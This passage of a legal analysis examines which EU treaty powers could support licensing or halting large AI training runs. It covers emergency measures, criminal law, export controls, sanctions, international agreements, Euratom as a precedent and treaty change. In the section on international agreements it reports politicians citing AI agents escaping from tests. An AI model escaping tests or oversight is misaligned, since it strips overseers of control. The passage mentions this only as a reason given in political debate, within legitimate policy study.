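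In 1996 the Court also held that the reserve power cannot extend the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the treaties. Article 352 is therefore a possible basis for a halt if all 27 governments want one, but companies could still challenge the halt.

### Emergency measures under Article 122

Article 122 lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when supplies of certain products run short. Parliament has no vote on these measures, so Article 122 is the fastest way to pass binding rules.

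In 2022, after the war in Ukraine raised energy prices, the Council used Article 122 to introduce a levy on the surplus profits of oil, gas, coal and refinery companies. The levy applied to profits more than 20 per cent above the previous four years' average. The Belgian Constitutional Court and the Irish High Court asked the Court of Justice whether Article 122 was the right legal basis. On 22 October 2026, Advocate General Rantos advised that it was. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General Rantos* (2026) reports his view that the levy was an urgent, temporary and proportionate economic measure, and lawful because it was exceptional. His opinion does not bind the Court, which will rule later.

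The second pending case concerns SAFE, a programme of loans that help member states buy military equipment. The Council adopted it under Article 122 in 2025, and Parliament decided that August to challenge the legal basis. Parliament asked the Court to keep the programme running until it ruled, according to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*. The Council's lawyers described the case, C-560/25, in *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025). The Court had apparently not decided it by early December 2026. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) sees SAFE as part of a trend, begun in the pandemic, of using emergency powers without involving Parliament.

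If the Court follows Rantos, Article 122 could probably support a short pause in large training runs after an AI-driven attack had disrupted electricity or payments across Europe. The Council would have to explain how the pause would help the economy recover, for example by preventing further attacks while companies repaired their systems. A pause to prevent a future catastrophe would have a much weaker link to the economic situation, and a permanent ban would not be an emergency measure. The judgment on SAFE may show how far the Court will let the Council use an economic power for security.

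### Health, civil protection and the environment

Under Article 168(5), the EU can help member states monitor cross-border health threats and warn each other about them. It could fund research into how models might help someone make a pathogen and set up an alert system for dangerous results. Under Article 196, it could support shared teams of experts or joint exercises for a large AI-driven cyberattack. The EU could not use either article to require a developer to stop training, because both exclude harmonisation.

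The environment power in Article 192 allows binding rules and covers risks to human health that come through the environment. The 1990 directive on laboratory work with micro-organisms is a useful precedent for containment rules and might support precautions at an AI laboratory that used models to design organisms. A law on training in general would be much harder to justify, since most of the dangers of a superintelligent system have little to do with air, water or wildlife. The ruling against Poland also means that the EU could not justify such a law by the environmental damage an AI catastrophe might cause.

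### Making development a crime

The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes that the AI Act leaves AI-enabled cyberattacks mostly to earlier laws that make cyberattacks a crime. The EU adopts its criminal law directives under Article 83, which can be used in two ways.

Article 83(2) TFEU lets the EU require criminal penalties when they are essential for enforcing rules it has already harmonised. The EU could use this power to make training without a licence a crime, but only if the licence requirement itself had a valid legal basis.

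The first paragraph applies without a link to the market. It lists serious cross-border crimes, including terrorism and computer crime, for which the EU can define offences and set minimum penalties. The Council can add to the list by unanimity, with Parliament's consent, if developments in crime justify it. It added breaches of EU sanctions in 2022. The Council could in theory add the reckless development of uncontrollable AI, and a directive could then require member states to make it a crime.

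The most direct way for the EU to outlaw development itself under the present treaties may be to make it a crime under Article 83, though no court or author cited here has proposed this. Article 83 was written to coordinate the fight against existing crime, so a government could object that the EU was using it to regulate an industry by calling its work a crime. The objection would be weaker if several member states had already made such development an offence.

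Even a valid directive would not apply in every member state. Denmark does not take part in EU criminal law, and Ireland can choose to stay out. Any government can also suspend the procedure if it thinks a draft would affect fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system.

### Trade controls and sanctions

A 2021 regulation based on Article 207 requires companies to get a licence to export listed dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The requirement also covers electronic transfers. In 1995 the Court confirmed that such controls belong to trade policy even though their purpose is security. The EU could add the weights of dangerous models to the list, so that a developer in the EU would need a licence to export them.

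The trade power can also be used to ban a trade. EU rules, most recently from 2019, ban the import and export of equipment with no practical use except torture or execution. A ban on superintelligence could therefore rest on this power even though it would leave no lawful market, but it would cover only trade with other countries. The rules on torture equipment do not stop companies from making it in the EU, and controls on AI exports would not stop a developer from training a model and keeping it in the EU. In the ruling on cigarettes made for export, the Court held that Article 207's predecessor should not have been used as a second legal basis, because the law at issue was mainly about the internal market.

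Foreign and security policy can reach further abroad. The member states can agree unanimously on a position that binds them all, such as seeking a worldwide halt, but they cannot pass legislation in this field. They can also impose sanctions, which the Council makes binding on companies under Article 215 TFEU. Since 2019 the EU has been able to freeze the assets of people and organisations anywhere in the world that are responsible for serious cyberattacks threatening the EU or its member states.

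Of these tools, therefore, only sanctions could directly target a foreign developer that sells nothing in the EU. Freezing a company's assets for training a dangerous model, before any attack, would be new. Every member state's government would have to agree to it, and the company could challenge its listing in the EU courts.

### An international agreement

European politicians who want to restrain the most advanced AI have mostly called for an international agreement. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) describes an October debate in which Sergey Lagodinsky proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would include the United States and China, modelled on arms control. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and mandatory tests before AI systems reach the market.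 On 12 November, Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133 that also called for an international agreement, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

These reports give the politicians' reasons, such as AI agents escaping from tests and the comparison with nuclear weapons, but no legal reasoning about which treaty article the EU would use.

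Article 216 sets out when the EU can conclude an international agreement, and Article 218 sets out the procedure. The Council authorises the negotiations and concludes the agreement, and Parliament must consent if the agreement covers a field where it legislates on equal terms with the Council. The EU must also identify a legal power over the agreement's subject. In September 2024 it signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy on the basis of Article 114. The convention lets countries exclude their national security activities.

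A treaty banning the development of superintelligence worldwide would go well beyond Article 114, so the member states would probably have to sign it alongside the EU, as a "mixed agreement". The EU would take on the obligations about selling and exporting models, and each state would take on those about research, criminal law and its armed forces. The 27 national ratifications might take years, although the parties could agree to apply some parts provisionally.

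If such an agreement required every country to license large training runs but let each choose how, it could also strengthen the case for an EU training licence, as the tobacco guidelines did for the menthol ban. It would help less with a total ban, which leaves national laws little room to differ.

Before the EU concluded the agreement, a member state or an EU institution could ask the Court for an opinion on whether the EU had the necessary powers. If the Court found that it did not, the agreement could not enter into force unless its parties changed it or the EU revised its treaties. This is an advantage over ordinary legislation, whose validity the Court might not examine until years after it passes.

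### Euratom, a treaty for one dangerous technology

In 1957, the governments that founded the European Economic Community also signed a separate treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. That treaty is still in force, and it gives the EU institutions powers over nuclear technology that they lack over AI.

- **Safety standards.** The Council can set binding standards to protect workers and the public from radiation, without showing any effect on trade. In 2002 the Court held that this includes a power to make member states run a licensing system for nuclear installations.
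- **Dangerous experiments.** Under Article 34, a state where someone plans "particularly dangerous experiments" must consult the Commission on extra safety measures. If the experiments could affect another member state, it needs the Commission's assent.
- **Inspection.** Commission inspectors can enter nuclear sites, examine records and question staff to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material from its declared use.
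- **Sanctions.** The Commission can withdraw nuclear material from a company or put the company under outside administration for up to four months. It did the latter to a German fuel manufacturer in 1990, and the Court upheld the decision in 1993.

Article 34 is close in principle to a training licence, because it applies before the experiment and depends on the danger to other countries, without requiring anyone to show that a product will cross a border. Under the AI Act, the Commission cannot take control of a developer or remove a model from its servers.

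Euratom has limits too. Its founders wanted to promote nuclear power as well as control it, and Parliament is only consulted on the safety standards. Euratom also does not cover military uses, as the Court confirmed in 2005 in a case about a British naval reactor. A treaty written for AI would probably contain a similar exclusion, because every government would have to agree to the treaty.

Nuclear material is also easier to account for than software. Inspectors can weigh uranium and notice if any is missing, but a developer can copy a model without anything going missing. The nearest equivalent would be tracking the specialised chips that large training runs need.

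### Changing the treaties

A new treaty article would be the most secure basis for a training licence or a halt to development. It could give the EU power to prevent catastrophic risks from AI at every stage, including research, and state whether the Council decides by majority or unanimity.

Energy offers a precedent. For years the EU regulated energy markets under what is now Article 114. In 2009 the Lisbon Treaty added Article 194, a specific power over energy, and Bergström's *EU Rulemaking in Response to Crisis* describes how the legal basis of energy law shifted to it. The governments also used the new article to preserve each state's right to choose between energy sources, and a new article on AI might similarly protect national control over data centres or public research.

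The treaties have a simplified procedure for amending the EU's internal policies, but it cannot increase the EU's powers. A new power over AI would need the ordinary procedure, in which the governments agree on the text and every member state ratifies it. This can be slow compared with the pace of AI development. Governments signed the Lisbon Treaty in December 2007, and it took effect two years later, after Irish voters rejected it in June 2008 and then approved it in a second vote.

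A group of willing member states could move faster by making a separate treaty among themselves. The euro countries did this in 2012 to create a permanent rescue fund, which was established within eight months of signing, and the Court upheld the arrangement that November. States with large data centres could likewise agree to license training on their territory. They would have to comply with EU law, so they could not add conditions for selling models that the AI Act already covers. But if the act's exclusion of research and testing leaves those activities to national law, such a treaty could require a licence for training without giving the EU any new power.
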